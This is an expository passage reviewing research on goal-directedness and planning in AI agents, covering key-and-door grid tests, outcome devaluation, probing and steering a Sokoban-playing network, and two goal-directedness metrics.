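In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a needed/not-needed pair on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with an explanation of what keys and doors do, and had to reach a goal square. In one version a locked door blocked the way, and in the other the researchers removed the door but left the key.

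The model picked up the key in all 100 runs with the door and in 17 per cent of runs without the door. It reached the goal in 100 per cent of runs with the door and 98.9 per cent without, so its success rate hardly reflected the useless trips to the key. In the version without a door, 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key, so the key still attracted it somewhat. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association.

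This is much better than "always fetch the key", which would give 100 per cent in both versions. But a model could get the same result with the rule "fetch the key if there is a door". Leaving a locked door in the grid, away from the route to the goal, would test for this rule.

A third grid had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, which Arghal and colleagues take as a bias towards keys. They also ran the same grid without a key but did not report how often the model took that route, so it may have preferred that side anyway. Its success rate was 71.4 per cent with the key and 75.5 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance with about 100 runs of each.

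### Why stored values go out of date

Outcome devaluation, the test that showed that rats press a lever to get food, would be stricter than adding spare keys. Many trained networks would probably fail it because of how they learn.

Suppose that an agent can pick up a key, open a lock and take an object worth 10 points, or else take a snack worth 5 points straight away. It has no model of the world. It stores one number for each action, the reward it expects from then on, and each further step reduces that reward by 10 per cent. After long training it has these values:

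| Action | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Take the object | 10 |
| Open the lock | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Pick up the key | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Take the snack | 5 |

The agent fetches the key because its value, 8.1, is higher than the snack's, 5. The experimenter then spoils the object and places the agent in front of it until the agent's value for taking it drops to 0. Back at the start, the agent still fetches the key, because its values for the key and the lock have not changed. An agent with a model of the task would follow the chain from key to lock to object, find nothing of value at the end, and take the snack.

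The first agent can correct itself only by making useless trips. Suppose that each time it acts, it moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards 0.9 times the value of the next action. On the first trip the value of opening the lock falls from 9 to 8.1, but the value of the key does not change, because the lock was still worth 9 when the agent picked up the key. After n trips the key is worth

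0.9ⁿ × (8.1 + 0.9n),

which first falls below 5 after 14 trips. Disconnecting the lock instead of spoiling the object would lead to the same 14 trips, if each failed attempt ended the trip.

Researchers usually switch off learning before a test, so a trained network may never correct itself. The agent in the key mazes also had no memory of earlier frames. It could see on the screen how many keys it held, but it could not learn during an episode that further keys were useless. A network with memory, or a language model that can read a record of its earlier attempts, can in principle adjust without retraining. A network without a model of the world can in principle also do this if it has learned to recognise spoiled objects by sight.

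Neuroscientists have used the same contrast to explain animal behaviour, modelling goal-directed control as planning with a model and habit as learning without one (*Predictive representations*, 2024). *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts question this view and link habits to repetition instead. The worked example supports that doubt. The key's value stays at 8.1 once it gets there, so the agent is as insensitive to devaluation after 500 trips as after 5,000. Rats, by contrast, usually begin sensitive to devaluation and become less so with practice.

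Some evidence suggests that a learned model helps when a key task changes. In *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents had to pick up a key and then unlock a chest. An agent that planned with a few selected objects at a time did better in unfamiliar grids than both an agent that planned without this restriction and one that did not plan. However, picking up the key earned half of the reward, so all three agents had a reason to fetch it whether or not they connected it with the chest.

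In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe a full devaluation experiment for a trained agent but report no results. The experiment would compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour, weak goal-directed control and excessive habit. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, make an outcome worthless, and test both without feedback so that neither could learn from the test. They would also check whether each copy had retained the link between each response and its outcome, since losing that link can look like habit.

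Schulz and Scheuber consider a further step most important: silencing the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response. If the agent then stops working for the worthless outcome, that link was responsible. They argue that behaviour alone reveals little, because devaluation tasks are so simple that an agent could solve them in many ways. Their test requires an agent whose habits and goal-directed choices depend on separable parts, which an ordinary network may not have.

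They also describe their own experiment, which changed what an agent's actions cause. They trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and earned equally many rewards, but the rewards depended on the actions for only one of them. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 65,000 experiments. The effect of training therefore depended on whether a model's actions mattered. A test with a disconnected lock would measure whether a model drops an action that has stopped working, but this experiment measured only later learning.

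### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Measurements inside a network can show whether it prepares its steps in advance. Researchers have often tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Order also matters, because the player may have to move one box aside to reach another.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play using only reward. It has a memory and processes each position several times before it moves, but its designers gave it no model of the game. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early evidence that such networks plan. DRC rivalled networks designed to plan, and it played better when it had extra time to compute, as Taufeeque and colleagues also reported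 in 2024. But a network that relied on complicated rules of thumb might also benefit from extra time.

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC network that played on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and uses them to guide its actions.

To look for plans they used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. One of their probes predicted, for each square, in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Another predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each layer of the network holds 32 numbers for every square. If g is this list of numbers and w_k is the probe's list of 32 weights for answer k, the probe gives that answer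 the score

l_k = w_k · g,

which means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score is the prediction.

Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about its future moves that a simple classifier could not get from the board alone. Using such small probes matters because a large one might solve the puzzle on its own and find a plan that the network never made.

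When the researchers drew the predictions for a whole board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the network first marked a short route that turned out to be impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. This looks like evaluation, but Bush and colleagues give examples of it and do not report how often it happens.

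The researchers tested the effect of extra computation by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 more rounds of processing. The probes' predictions became more accurate over those rounds. Accuracy here measures only how well the predictions matched what the agent went on to do, so it would rise whether the network was improving its plan or merely settling on one, good or bad.

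A second comparison bears more directly on the quality of the plans. Bush and colleagues saved 50 versions of the network during early training and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each could solve when given five thinking steps. The versions whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from thinking. Many abilities improve together during training, so this correlation alone does not show that the plans produced the gain.

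### Altering the plan

To find out whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. Adding the weights for an answer to the activity at a square,

g′ = g + w_k,

makes the network represent that answer more strongly. They built levels with a short and a long route, wrote "never" onto squares of the short route and wrote a direction at the start of the long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The table shows how often it solved the level by the long route instead. For comparison, the researchers also added random weights of similar size.

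| Layer | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights, which served as a control, sent the agent along the long route in about 30 per cent of the levels that concerned its own path, so part of the effect comes from simply disturbing the network. The rest of the effect is large, except for boxes in the first layer.

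In the published examples, the researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, and the network filled in the rest of the plan. This is better evidence of planning than a change in the next move alone would be, because an experimenter could force a single move without affecting any plan.

The experiment shows that the network acts on its representation of future pushes, but not that it represents one push as being for the sake of another. One could test for this by taking a level in which the agent has to move box A aside before it can push box B, and writing "never" along B's route. If the agent moves A aside only to make way for B, it should now push A directly to A's target.

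Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a DRC network without repeated processing, in a network of a different type, and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Why decoding a subgoal is not enough

A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but the network may not use it. For example, a key is visible in the picture, so some trace of its position will probably survive inside the network whether or not it affects any decision. The video transformer tested on BIB carried clear information about the key's position but wrongly predicted when the key would vanish.

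Arghal and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-OSS-20B. In grids without keys, they trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The best probes identified about 70 per cent of cells correctly. They placed the goal and the agent roughly in the right area but often missed walls. The model's next ten moves were harder to predict. After reasoning, a probe predicted the first move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. It seldom predicted five moves in a row correctly, either before or after reasoning.

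They used the reconstructed maps to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe had read out. This suggests that the model often chose moves that fitted an inaccurate internal map of the grid. But the figure needs a baseline, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even an unrelated map would make many wrong moves look right by chance.

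They then tried to change the model's moves by replacing some of its activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing it in a single layer, at the places where the probes worked, had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs its move. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so that result is weak evidence that the model uses the map the probes found.

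Failed interventions are also ambiguous, because a model may store the same information in several places, so that altering one copy makes no difference. An intervention is most convincing when it changes one represented fact and the behaviour changes in the specific way expected from that change, as it did in Sokoban. In a key test, researchers could make the network represent the barrier as open. A network that seeks the key as a means of opening the barrier should then walk past the key, even though the barrier on the screen is still closed.

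### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have also tried to express in a single number how strongly an agent pursues a goal. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define, measures how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal than by guessing. For a single choice among m actions it is

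MEG = max E[ln π_β(a | s)] − ln(1/m),

where E is the average over what the agent actually does in each situation s, and π_β(a | s) is the probability of action a for an agent that pursues the goal with reliability β. The maximum is over all values of β. The probabilities follow the same softmax formula that HBToM uses. For a series of choices, one adds up the terms.

Suppose cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives this move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives each direction a probability of 0.5, for an average of ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from it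 also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its moves equally well.

Whether the measure can distinguish a means from an end depends on the scenes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices are connected with an outcome only through some intermediate condition, the agent scores at least as high for that condition as for the outcome. They call such a condition a pseudo-terminal goal. For example, if the barrier is closed in every scene, having the key is a pseudo-terminal goal.

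A needed/not-needed pair removes this ambiguity, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an agent either fetches the key or walks straight to the object, and loses the object if it fetches the key unnecessarily. One agent fetches the key only when the barrier is closed, and another always fetches it.

| | Barrier always closed: score for key | Barrier always closed: score for object | Barrier closed half the time: score for key | Barrier closed half the time: score for object |
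|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the key when needed | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always fetches the key | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

When the barrier is always closed, the scores are identical. When it is closed half the time, a liking for keys fully predicts the second agent's behaviour but does not help predict the first's. The tester still has to think of measuring both the key and the object, because the measure can only detect goals the tester has included. The tester must also be able to run many different ways of acting in the same environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect the measure to become impractical in complex environments. They add that applying it to a language model's text would not be very informative, because any consistent behaviour looks perfectly directed at producing itself.

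Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use a different measure for language models. They ask how much of its ability a model applies to the goal it has been given:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. They estimate R_c by testing each part of the task separately. If random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm and it builds one of 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

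In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong, so it should measure each block several times. Measuring is an instrumental action here because it helps only by showing which blocks to choose. All eight models, from 2025 and earlier, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step towards building a tower than when estimating a height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. Most models fell short of a full score, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close.

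This measure can detect a model that neglects a useful means but not one that pursues a useless means, because it counts only the height of the tower. A model that kept measuring blocks long after it knew which were tallest would score no worse. Everitt and colleagues saw some of the weaker models get stuck repeating measurements, and they acknowledge that the number of measurements does not distinguish deliberate persistence from habit. Subtracting a small amount from the score for each measurement would reveal the unnecessary ones, just as a fixed penalty for picking up a key reveals an agent that collects every key it sees.
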